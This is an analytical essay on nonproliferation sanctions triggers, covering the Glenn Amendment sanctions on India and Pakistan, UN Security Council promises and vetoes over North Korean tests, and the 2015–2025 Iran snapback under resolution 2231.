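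President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Pakistan borders Afghanistan, and the United States would soon need its help again for a war there. The sanctions had lasted three years and four months, though Congress and Clinton had removed many of them within the first seven months. Part of the original threat survived, because under the 1999 law a waiver lapses if the country explodes another nuclear device.

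Neither India nor Pakistan had done much of what Washington had asked for. In November 1998 Talbott listed five steps, including signing and ratifying the treaty banning all nuclear tests, halting production of bomb material, and limiting missiles. The White House announced the first waivers that month, citing a pause in testing, promises on the test ban treaty and export controls, and participation in talks. Neither country has signed the treaty. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, said in December 1998 that his country would not sign while sanctions remained. Because section 102(b) set no conditions for relief, Congress could grant relief for wheat, and later for business and the war on terrorism, without appearing to break any rule.

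The political scientist Nicholas Miller recommends prompt sanctions relief and earlier consultation with Congress when the executive negotiates a nonproliferation deal (CNAS 2019). Both would help a target believe that compliance is worthwhile. In 1998 and 1999, the problem was instead that relief came whether or not the target complied.

Glenn also had second thoughts, and told the Senate in July 1998 that Congress should avoid sanctions laws that give the president no role, except in very special circumstances such as those of 1981. Under his 1994 law, a determined minority of senators could block relief for reasons unrelated to the original offence. He proposed letting the president delay any mandatory sanction for 45 days, followed by 15 days of congressional session. Congress would vote on any recommendation to drop the sanction, without a filibuster (unlimited debate that prevents a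 vote). Sanctions that took effect would be reviewed after two years and every year after that. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had complained that sanctions without waivers were "just blunt instruments". Rydell answered that this one had proved very flexible in practice, perhaps too flexible.

### What the sanctions cost

The direct American penalty on India was small. India had been due to receive $54.3 million in development aid in the 1998 fiscal year, and two-thirds of that went to projects such as child health and polio prevention, which the law allowed to continue. According to Hathaway, India lost $12 million in direct aid, $9 million in housing loan guarantees, and another $4–5 million approved in earlier years. American food aid of about $92 million a year continued.

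Other governments withheld far more. Japan suspended loans to India that were reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, along with $26 million in grants. Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark announced smaller measures. The main industrial powers also agreed to postpone World Bank and IMF loans that did not serve basic human needs. But the exception for basic needs was broad, and in June 1998 the American administration reportedly endorsed a World Bank loan of $543 million to India as chiefly humanitarian. These figures understate the damage because they leave out lost trade and higher borrowing costs, but the sums withheld were not crippling for a country of nearly a billion people.

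The sanctions hurt Pakistan more than India. Pakistan had already lost most of its American aid, so the new sanctions could cut little more of it. According to the White House's *Glenn Amendment*, a fact sheet from 2000, the most serious new restriction for Pakistan was American opposition to loans from international institutions. The Congressional Research Service judged that sanctions affected Pakistan severely and led it to raise the possibility of defaulting on its debts. Fear of what might follow a collapse in Pakistan limited how hard Washington was willing to press. By late November Pakistan had an IMF rescue package worth more than $5.5 billion, larger than all the American aid it had received in the 1980s.

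This helps to explain why sanctions that the law made nearly certain did not deter India. The harm they would do was small compared with what India's leaders expected to gain from testing. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which took office in March 1998 at the head of a shaky coalition, had long wanted to test, and polls had shown solid majorities in favour. Sanctions would hurt Pakistan more, but it was also under more pressure to test once India had done so. The United States had already cut off aid to Pakistan in 1990, which left it with less to threaten.

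### Did the threat deter anyone?

Glenn conceded that the threat of sanctions had failed in its main purpose, since India and Pakistan tested anyway. Rydell thought this standard too harsh, arguing that people break laws against murder every day and nobody proposes to repeal them. He also pointed to two tests that India had prepared and then called off. R. Venkataraman, a former Indian president, said that preparations were complete in 1983, when he was defence minister, and that the government shelved the test because of "international pressure". India prepared another test in 1995 and again called it off under international pressure.

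The Indian evidence has some value, but it does not separate the law's effect from other influences. In 1995 the United States detected preparations for a test and pressed India's government directly. In 1998 it missed the preparations, so it could not apply the same pressure. India's government had also changed, and the Congressional Research Service thought domestic politics was probably why India tested in 1998 and not in 1995. Rydell's other statistic, that only two countries had broken the rule in 18 years of mandatory sanctions, is even weaker evidence because very few countries had a bomb they could detonate.

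*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) examines a general problem that researchers call a selection effect. The threat of sanctions itself determines which cases end up in the record of imposed sanctions. Suppose twenty governments consider starting a nuclear weapons programme. Fifteen depend on American trade and protection, believe the threat of sanctions, and do not start. The other five have little to lose, so they start, and they continue after the United States imposes sanctions. A study of only the imposed sanctions would count five failures in five attempts, although the threat deterred fifteen of the twenty governments.

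The record would look the same if those fifteen governments had never wanted a bomb. To find out whether the threat of sanctions deterred them, a researcher has to compare countries that are more and less vulnerable to sanctions, before and after the threat became credible.

Miller dates that change to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law and the United States began to impose them regularly. He analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, built a data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the nuclear programmes of South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He uses "vulnerability" to mean economic and security dependence on the United States, which he divides in his later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), into trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. If he is right, dependent countries should have become less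 likely to start nuclear programmes once the threat of sanctions was credible, while the behaviour of less dependent countries should have changed little.

Miller reports evidence that, since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred governments from starting new ones, and so helped to reduce the number of countries seeking the bomb. Those that went ahead were, in his words, "insulated, inward-looking regimes". Glenn had similarly thought that the threat of sanctions helped in South Korea and Taiwan because both relied so heavily on the United States. Pakistan took a great deal of American money in the 1980s and built a bomb anyway, but this also fits Miller's argument, since Pakistan had good reason to doubt that Washington would carry out the threat during the Afghan war.

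In a published roundtable on the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) broadly accepted that sanctions had worked but questioned how much of the credit they deserve. Julia Macdonald noted that countries that export nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s and began to restrict what they sold. A government that gave up on a bomb around 1980 may have done so because it feared sanctions or because it could no longer buy the equipment. The sanctions laws and the export restrictions both came soon after India's first nuclear explosion in 1974, so comparing the years before and after cannot easily separate their effects.

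Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union. In Coe's view, the two superpowers colluded to keep the bomb from their allies, because each expected the other to arm its friends if it armed its own. The restraint of American allies would then be partly due to Soviet policy. Coe also doubted Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. He expected both to work under similar conditions, because a reward raises the value of staying non-nuclear and a sanction lowers the value of a bomb. The two are hard to tell apart in a country such as South Korea, where the American protection it stood to lose was also its reward for holding back.

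Even if Miller is entirely right, his result gives little support to the trigger that Clinton used in 1998. He measured whether governments started nuclear programmes. India and Pakistan had started theirs before the threat became credible, so his argument implies that sanctions would not stop them. The Symington Amendment, with its ban on enrichment trade, threatens a government near the start of its programme, when it has spent little and can stop quietly. A penalty for an explosion comes after the government has paid for and built the bomb, so it can deter only the test, which a country may not need. Glenn told the Senate that, with supercomputers to simulate explosions, a country could probably now acquire nuclear weapons without testing.

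## The Security Council's promises to act on North Korean tests

Under Glenn's 1994 law, penalties on India followed once President Clinton had made his finding. In its trigger clauses about nuclear tests, the UN Security Council only promised to act and left the response to a later decision. It made several such promises about North Korea between 2012 and 2017, in increasingly firm wording. The condition in the last one was met in 2022, but China and Russia, which had both voted for that promise, vetoed the response.

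### How the wording hardened

North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009. Each time, the Council imposed sanctions and told it to stop testing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The ban also covered satellite launches, because rockets that can reach orbit use much the same technology as long-range missiles. On 13 April 2012, North Korea tried to launch a satellite and failed. Three days later, the Council issued a presidential statement, which needs the consent of all fifteen members but no vote. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Democratic People's Republic of Korea's Satellite Launch* (2012), the members declared their determination "to take action accordingly" if there was another launch or a nuclear test.

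Bruce Klingner, a Korea specialist at the Heritage Foundation in Washington, discussed the clause with officials in Seoul, who read it as requiring a new resolution after a nuclear test. Chung (2012), in *UNSC step no magic bullet to block NK nuke test*, reported his reply that the wording was "very vague" and that China would certainly deny it required a new resolution. Klingner was right about the text, because "action" could mean a resolution, another statement or a letter, and the members had not said what "accordingly" referred to.

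The same statement contained a much tighter clause. It gave the Council's sanctions committee, on which all fifteen members sit, fifteen days to add more companies and goods to the sanctions lists. If the committee failed, the Council would do so itself within another five days. The committee had been deadlocked for years, but on 2 May it reported that it had listed three North Korean companies, its first additions since July 2009, according to *DPRK (North Korea)* (2012) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The deadline probably helped. It probably also helped that the launch had already happened and the members had already agreed to punish it, so the committee only had to pick the names. When governments promise to act on a future test, by contrast, they commit themselves before they know what they will want.

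North Korea put a satellite into orbit on 12 December 2012. Council members recalled their April promise the same day, and the United States and China then bargained for more than a month. Security Council Report's *February 2013 Monthly Forecast* (2013) describes the result as a compromise. The United States wanted a resolution with new sanctions, while China wanted a "prudent, moderate" response and would apparently have preferred another presidential statement. They settled on a resolution that extended the existing sanctions to four more people and six more organisations. Until then China had accepted sanctions resolutions only after nuclear tests, so the April promise may have helped the United States to get one after a rocket launch, although this was also North Korea's second launch of the year and, unlike the first, it had succeeded.

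In *Resolution 2087* (2013), the members of the UN Security Council promised "significant action" if North Korea carried out a further launch or test. Two days later North Korea announced that it would launch more rockets and carry out "a nuclear test of higher level". It exploded its third nuclear device on 12 February 2013, three weeks after the resolution. The Council condemned the test within hours, but Global Issues' *North Korea Defies World Body with Third Nuke Test* (2013) reported that the significant action "will have to wait". The members unanimously approved new sanctions on 7 March. In the UN Security Council's *Text of Resolution 2094* (2013), they also changed the promise again, to "further significant measures", and they kept that phrase through the next three nuclear tests.

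The largest change came in December 2017, after North Korea launched a missile on 28 November that seemed able to reach most of the United States. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017) repeated the old phrase and added a promise that if North Korea (the DPRK) conducted another nuclear test or launched an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the Council "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum". Earlier promises had only expressed a determination. The new one began with "decides", the verb the Council uses for binding orders, and named a commodity that North Korea has to import.

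Even so, the members had not set an amount or a date. A resolution that lowered the oil limit by one barrel ten years later would have met the wording. The members also still had to vote, and unless they passed a new resolution, North Korea's oil supply would stay as it was.

Another part of the same resolution comes closer to a self-executing response. It limits North Korea's imports to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. Countries that supply refined products must report their deliveries every thirty days. When the reported deliveries add up to 95% of the limit, the committee's secretary must tell all UN members to stop selling until the next year, without any vote.

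However, the secretary can add up only what governments report. In July 2018 the United States told the committee that smugglers moving fuel between ships at sea had already taken North Korea over the limit. It asked for an immediate halt to sales, but Russia and China put the request on hold. Four years later American diplomats were still trying to blacklist five ships over petroleum deliveries that had not been reported on time.

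The drafters could have written the missile clause in a similar way, for example by having both oil limits fall by a quarter thirty days after the Secretary-General confirmed a launch. China supplied most of North Korea's oil and could have vetoed such a text, though it had accepted a reversed vote on Iran two years earlier.

### Did the promises make the Council faster?

If a promise to act has any effect, it should shorten the debate after a test, because members have already agreed to take some action. The table shows the time from each event to the resolution adopted in response.

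| Event | Resolution | Days | Promise in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | 5 | A general warning, three days old |
| Nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June 2009 | 18 | None |
| Satellite launch, 12 December 2012 | 2087, 22 January 2013 | 41 | "Take action accordingly" |
| Nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 2094, 7 March 2013 | 23 | "Significant action" |
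| Nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | 2270, 2 March 2016 | 56 | "Further significant measures" |
| Nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November 2016 | 82 | The same |
| Nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September 2017 | 8 | The same |
| ICBM launch, 28 November 2017 | 2397, 22 December 2017 | 24 | The same |
| ICBM launch, 24 March 2022 | None (vetoed on 26 May 2022) | – | Further limits on petroleum |

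For nuclear tests alone, the Council took an average of 11.5 days to act before it had made any of these promises and 42 days afterwards. Six tests are too few to show that promises slow the Council down, but there is no sign that promises speed it up. The 2006 test belongs in the "before" group a little less clearly than the table suggests, because North Korea had announced it in advance and the Council had replied with a statement, reprinted in *Sanction List* (2023), that a test would "jeopardize peace, stability and security".

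After 2013, the Council took as long as 82 days to act and as little as 8 under practically the same promise, so something other than the wording must explain the difference.

Part of the answer is what the United States asked for and how much it would cost China. The first sanctions, in 2006, fell mainly on weapons and luxury goods, which China could give up at little cost. The American ambassador said at the time that the United States had also advised other members three months earlier to get ready for further action, according to a repost of the debate titled *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1718*. By 2016, the sanctions left to negotiate were on coal and other minerals, which Chinese companies were buying, and the 82 days ended in a cap on North Korea's coal exports.

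In September 2017 the Council acted quickly on North Korea's oil supply, an even more sensitive matter. President Trump had threatened the country with "fire and fury" a month earlier, and China had reason to fear a war on its border. The Americans circulated a draft within days of the test and pressed for a vote on 11 September. They dropped the complete oil embargo in their first version and accepted a cap to get that vote. A quick response can therefore mean that members were alarmed, or that one of them accepted weaker measures.

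The table also makes the Council look more reliable than it was, because it leaves out most of the launches that got no resolution. From 2012 the promises covered any further launch, with no minimum range. North Korea fired more than twenty ballistic missiles in 2016 alone, and members answered most of these with a press statement at best. On a strict reading, the Council was breaking its promises years before 2022. Few people complained, perhaps because nobody had expected it to pass a resolution after every short-range missile. When drafters define a trigger so broadly that it is met every few weeks, they teach the target that most violations will bring no penalty.

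### The veto of May 2022

On 24 March 2022 North Korea launched an ICBM. The next day the United States announced that it would propose a resolution to tighten the sanctions. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) describes the next nine weeks. The United States first negotiated privately with China, then sent a draft to all members on 12 April. At the first round of talks, two days later, China and Russia said they did not support the draft. They repeated this at later rounds, proposed no changes to the text and did not attend the last round.

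The other members did negotiate, and their main dispute was about oil. The United States wanted to cut the limits on North Korea's oil imports by 50%. Some members objected that North Korea was already allowed less oil than it needed, and that such a cut might harm the population without hindering the weapons programmes. The United States then reduced the proposed cut to 25%. The final text, *United States of America: draft resolution* (2022), would have lowered the annual limits to 3 million barrels of crude oil and 375,000 barrels of refined products. The paragraphs setting these limits both cited the 2017 promise.

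North Korea launched another ICBM on 25 May. The Council voted the next day, with thirteen members in favour and China and Russia against.

Neither of them denied that the trigger event had happened. The United States counted six ICBM launches that year and Security Council Report counted two, because the American figure included shorter flights that Washington believed were tests of ICBM systems. Either count met the clause's requirement of one launch. The Council still could not respond, even though the trigger was far easier to establish than the one involving Japan's battleships in 1938.

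At the UN Security Council's *9048th meeting* (2022), the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, argued that the Council had made a commitment for exactly this situation and had to keep it. She said the Council had stayed silent because other members had told her that even a press statement might provoke North Korea, and that North Korea had fired 23 ballistic missiles since January. She also said the draft would have made it easier to send humanitarian aid. Japan's ambassador, speaking as a guest, added that every permanent member had agreed in 2017 to further restrictions on oil.

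China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, acknowledged that earlier resolutions called for action after another ICBM launch, but said members should decide together what action to take, rather than have it "dictated by a single member". This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 text, in which the members had already chosen petroleum. His other arguments were stronger. The resolutions also called for talks, and the paragraph containing the petroleum promise said the Council was ready to "suspend or lift" sanctions in light of North Korea's compliance. In China's view, North Korea had taken real steps in 2018 and the United States had given nothing in return. Zhang also said that less oil would "sever a lifeline" for ordinary people during an outbreak of COVID-19. Several governments that voted for the draft shared some of this concern, and Kenya's ambassador regretted the suffering long sanctions had caused.

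Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called new sanctions a dead end. He said the Council had been adding sanctions since 2006 without making the region safe or stopping the weapons programmes. He thought it futile to expect North Korea to disarm under the threat of more sanctions and in exchange for unsupported promises.

He may well have been right. But North Korea had already defied a decade of sanctions when Russia voted for the petroleum clause in 2017, so the same argument was a reason not to make the promise. Kydland and Prescott described how a plan can stop looking best when the time comes to carry it out. A self-executing response would have taken effect before anybody could reconsider. With a promise to act, members reconsider every time, and a government that has changed its mind can defend its vote as a new judgment of the facts.

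Both countries said they would have accepted a presidential statement instead. According to Security Council Report, neither circulated a text or said what it would contain. Thomas-Greenfield told the meeting that China, when pressed, would agree only to update a list of controlled weapons items, something the Council could already do.

She compared the veto with the unanimous votes of 2016 and 2017, asked "What has changed?" and answered that two permanent members were refusing to do their job. Relations between the permanent members had also changed. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month before the March launch, and the United States was leading a sanctions campaign against Russia. Zhang spent part of his speech on American alliances and submarine deals in the Pacific. North Korea had two protectors with vetoes in 2022, although one would have been enough to stop a response.

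The Americans might have done slightly better with a narrower proposal. Theirs would also have banned cruise missile launches and tobacco sales to North Korea and frozen the assets of the Lazarus Group, a team of hackers that works for North Korean military intelligence. None of this was in the promise of 2017. A draft containing only the oil cut would have made a veto look more clearly like a broken promise. It would probably still have failed, because Zhang objected more specifically to the oil cut than to any other measure. The Americans also seem to have lost faith in the petroleum clause. For the next ICBM launch or nuclear test, their draft went back to "further significant measures" and didn't mention oil.

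The veto set off another trigger clause. A month earlier the UN General Assembly, where all member states sit and none has a veto, had decided that its president must call a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Council. No further vote was needed. The Assembly met on schedule on 8 June, the first time it had used the rule, and China and Russia defended their votes. The Assembly could not impose sanctions, and governments had found the rule easy to accept because it leads only to a debate.

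### The four-year pause

Before the vote, Thomas-Greenfield said that North Korea had suspended its ICBM tests for five years after the Council promised to restrict petroleum. Her claim, if correct, would be evidence that the 2017 clause worked. The gap was a little over four years, but it still needs explaining, because North Korea had ignored the Council's earlier promises.

The petroleum clause was a more specific threat than the ones before it, and North Korea's later behaviour fits its terms fairly well. In May 2019 the country resumed testing shorter-range missiles, which the clause did not clearly cover, but it held off on the nuclear and ICBM tests that the clause did cover. This pause continued after Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, failed to reach a deal in Hanoi in February 2019. Although Kim said at the end of that year that he no longer felt bound by his own halt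 to testing, he launched no ICBM for two more years.

Diplomacy explains the start of the pause better than the clause does. Kim declared his nuclear force complete right after the November 2017 launch, more than three weeks before the Council adopted the clause. In January 2018 he offered to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. In April he announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, and in June he met Trump in Singapore. His halt covered roughly the same weapons as the petroleum clause, so the pattern of later testing fits either explanation. Trump had said publicly that short-range missiles did not bother him. North Korea may also have had no new ICBM ready. It first paraded a larger one in October 2020, when its borders were closed because of the pandemic.

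The end of the pause does not settle whether the clause had deterred North Korea from testing. By the American count, North Korea resumed ICBM testing on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when a new sanctions resolution had become much less likely. Deterrence theory would predict this, because the clause had become less credible even though its wording was the same. But North Korea's ruling party had said in January that it would consider restarting the tests it had suspended, so the decision may have come before the invasion. The fear of losing more oil could have helped to prolong the pause, but there is little reason to think that it caused the pause.

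After the veto, North Korea launched more ICBMs in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the Council imposed no new sanctions in any of those years.

### Losing the investigators

The Council had already failed to keep a similar promise on Syria. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the next month the Council decided in resolution 2118 to impose measures under Chapter VII if anybody in Syria used chemical weapons again. Russia, Syria's ally, voted for it. Because the Syrian government denied every accusation, the Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a joint team of investigators in 2015. In 2016 the team found that government forces had used chlorine in three attacks. Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions, and on 28 February 2017 Russia and China vetoed them. Nine members had voted in favour, which would have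 been enough without the vetoes. The team later blamed the government for a new sarin attack, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

Russia did the same to the investigators on North Korea in March 2024. The Council had created a panel of experts in 2009 to report to the sanctions committee on violations. The panel had seven experts at first and later eight, including one from each permanent member of the Council. Its work was often contentious, and China's objections kept its 2011 report from being published. But its reports gave all UN members a common account of who was breaking the sanctions and how.

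The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so Russia could not lift them with a veto. But the panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it, so a single veto could end it. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained and Russia voted against. Russia had also wanted the sanctions to require yearly renewal, which would have let any permanent member end them the same way.

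Russia also had a more immediate interest in the result, because the panel was investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions that Russia had voted for. Before the mandate expired on 30 April, UN monitors examined debris from a missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January and concluded that it was North Korean.

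In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. No permanent member can end it with a veto or hold up its reports. But it has no Chinese or Russian experts, so both governments can dismiss its findings as their rivals' work, and the Council has no duty to consider them. The team published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

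## The Iran snapback, 2015–2026

Under the snapback clause on Iran that the Security Council adopted in 2015, sanctions would return after a reported breach unless the Council agreed to keep them lifted. After a North Korean missile launch or nuclear test, by contrast, sanctions stayed as they were unless the Council agreed on new ones.

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it continued. On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for a power reactor but far below the 90% or so that a weapon needs, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would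 check that it complied. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The UN sanctions relief also took effect automatically, without another Council vote, when the IAEA reported in January 2016 that Iran had taken the first agreed steps.

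### How the snapback works

Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* set out the procedure. Any state in the deal may notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of a commitment. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the old sanctions lifted. If no Council member submits a draft within 10 days, the Council's president must. Unless the Council adopts the draft, its six resolutions of 2006–2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

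In Galbraith's terms, the activator is a single state, and the standard is that state's own belief. The state can trigger the snapback without a report from the IAEA or the agreement of a second government.

Under the reversed vote, the Security Council must vote to continue sanctions relief, so a permanent member can veto the relief but not the return of sanctions. To save the relief, Russia and China need nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or the United States. Sievers and Daws (2020) point out in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* that the draft can also fail without a veto. Seven abstentions would be enough to restore the sanctions, so the votes of the ten elected members matter too.

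Letting one state start the process risks wrongful sanctions, as in the earlier example of five veto holders. The resolution reduces this risk somewhat by letting the state that complained stop the process if it tells the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved. The returning sanctions also do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before their return, which gives companies some protection. But work under those contracts has to be consistent with the deal, with resolution 2231 and with "the previous resolutions", which are the ones that would return, so companies could not have relied on much protection.

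The clause could only restore sanctions on Iran. As a participant, Iran could have notified the Council of an American breach, but the result would have been sanctions on Iran itself. Its remedy was to stop complying, and in paragraph 13 the Council notes Iran's statement that it would treat a return of the sanctions, even in part, as grounds to do so. A government that used the snapback to defend the limits on Iran's programme therefore risked losing the limits that remained.

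The same resolution also reversed the usual voting rule for sales of nuclear equipment to Iran. A commission of the deal's parties reviewed each sale, and its recommendation took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days.

In August 2015 John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, called the snapback a "harmful precedent" that others could use to get around an American veto, as Sievers and Daws recount. The drafters had tried to limit any such effect with a paragraph stating that the deal set no precedent for other states.

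### The deal's dispute procedure

Paragraph 36 of the deal set out a procedure for complaints. A party that thought another was breaking its commitments could refer the matter to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat. The commission had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers then had another 15, and either side could ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion, alongside the ministers' review or instead of it, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* explains. After a final five days in the commission, a dissatisfied party could stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. The procedure could take 35 days and the snapback another 30, but the parties could extend the first two stages by consensus.

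France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this procedure on 14 January 2020, after Iran dropped the last operational limits on its enrichment. They said the step was meant to save the deal. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the parties extended the first stage indefinitely on 4 February. The three governments never took the dispute to the next stage.

Iran also started the procedure, in July 2020, which Crowell's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* counts as the second time it was used. Iran said it had already taken the necessary steps in 2018 and 2019, before it began to exceed the limits. It cited its president's letters to European leaders and a series of ministers' meetings as evidence. The Europeans answered that Iran had never used the formal channels, according to Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*. Five years later,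 Russia complained that the Europeans had never used them either.

### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Two years later his administration tried to use the snapback despite having left the deal. Resolution 2231 had kept a UN arms embargo on Iran for five years, and the embargo was due to end on 18 October 2020. The United States asked the Council to extend it, but only the Dominican Republic voted with the Americans on 14 August. Six days later the United States notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance.

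Whether the United States could start the snapback process depended on the word "participant". Paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants", and no later resolution had removed it. Bolton, despite his earlier objections, had argued in January that the United States could still start the process. The Europeans replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The White House had made this easy to argue by announcing in 2018 that it was "ceasing" American participation.

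Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members opposed the American move, and the Council's president declined to act on it. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, interviewed for Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, says the reason was that the United States had withdrawn from the deal. No one put a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief to a vote.

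The Council had not adopted a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so on 19 September the United States declared that they had returned by default. Almost every other government carried on as before, the UN did not restart its sanctions committee, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

Resolution 2231 lets the response take effect without a decision, but it names nobody to settle whether the notification was valid. In 2020 the other members settled that question in practice by ignoring the US notification. This spared Iran a penalty demanded by a government that had abandoned the deal, and it also gave Russia and China an example to follow five years later.

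### The votes of September 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By the agency's figures, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of the 60% material, and after the strikes nobody outside Iran could verify where it was.

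The three European governments wrote on 8 August that they would support delaying the snapback's expiry by six months. According to Britain, the conditions were that Iran resume cooperation with the IAEA, address concerns about the uranium and return seriously to negotiations. The three governments did not demand full compliance with the 2015 limits, and Davenport thought it unrealistic to expect that so soon after the bombing. On 28 August, with no agreement reached, they notified the Council and said the offer remained open for the next 30 days.

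On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. Russia called this serious progress. The Europeans wanted inspectors at the sites and an account of the uranium.

South Korea, the Council president that month, called a vote on 19 September on the draft to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

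The reversed vote still decided the outcome. Suppose the Council had voted under its ordinary rule on a proposal to restore the sanctions, and all nine opponents of relief had supported it.

| | Proposal to restore sanctions (ordinary rule) | Proposal to continue relief (resolution 2231) |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 9 | 4 |
| Against | 4 | 9 |
| Abstaining | 2 | 2 |
| Permanent members against | China, Russia | Britain, France, United States |
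| Does the proposal pass? | No | No |
| What happens to Iran | Relief continues | Sanctions return |

Neither proposal could pass a Council that was this divided, so the default settled the matter.

Russia and China made one more attempt on 26 September, with a draft that would have extended resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026 without conditions. It failed by the same vote, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, France's representative described eight days of talks in which Iran had refused any specific step on inspections or the uranium. Iran had offered "intermediate options" in place of talks with the United States. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that the United States had betrayed diplomacy and the Europeans had "buried it".

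The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, exactly 30 days after the notification. By comparison, after the Security Council began promising to act on North Korea's nuclear tests, it took an average of 42 days to respond to each one. But no state still in the Iran deal used the clause until more than six years after Iran began reducing its compliance in May 2019.

### How the expiry date affected the decision

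Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. The snapback would have ended with it, and the Council would have removed Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda. Iran valued this, according to Davenport, because it wanted other states to see it as a normal member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under paragraph 9, the resolution would expire unless the old sanctions had returned by that date.

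For the Europeans, this made the last few months different from the previous six years. Suppose an unused threat is worth 5 units a year to the government that holds it, because the target behaves a little better. Carrying out the threat brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 6 from the target's retaliation, for a net gain of 4. With years left, the government does better to wait, because it gains 5 this year and can still carry out the threat later. In the final weeks, waiting brings in almost nothing, and the government will lose the chance to gain 4 when the threat expires, so it carries out the threat even if the target has done nothing new.

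Both attempts to use the snapback came within two months of an expiry date. The Americans acted in August 2020 because the arms embargo was about to expire, and the Europeans acted in August 2025 because the whole resolution was. The Europeans did not use the snapback when the UN's restrictions on Iran's missile trade expired in October 2023, but they kept their own sanctions in place. They had less to lose by waiting then, because the snapback would be available for two more years.

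Davenport thought the Europeans were in a difficult position in 2025. Russia and China had not condemned Iran's breaches of its inspection agreement, so she doubted that the Council would ever agree on new measures once the snapback was gone. A notification needed 30 days to take effect, so the Europeans had to send it by mid-September to meet the October deadline. They also had reason to act before 1 October, when Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency and might have refused to put the draft to a vote.

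The expiry date probably explains why the Europeans acted in August 2025 rather than earlier or later, but Iran's refusal to admit inspectors explains why they did not stop. If they had cared only about preserving the threat of sanctions, they should have welcomed the Russian and Chinese draft, which offered six more months. They voted against it because Iran would have given nothing in return, and Denmark, Sierra Leone and Slovenia gave similar reasons. The Europeans had also set Iran a deadline with conditions, and letting it pass would have taught Iran to ignore the next one.

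An expiry date helped win Iran's agreement in 2015, since few governments would accept a permanent threat that one opponent could carry out at will. The drafters could have made the expiry depend on an IAEA finding as well as a date. The Council had already asked the IAEA, in paragraph 6, to report once it had concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. If the snapback had lasted until the Council received that report, the Europeans would have had no deadline to meet in 2025. Iran might well have refused such a clause, because the agency could take decades to reach that conclusion.

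### The dispute over whether the sanctions exist

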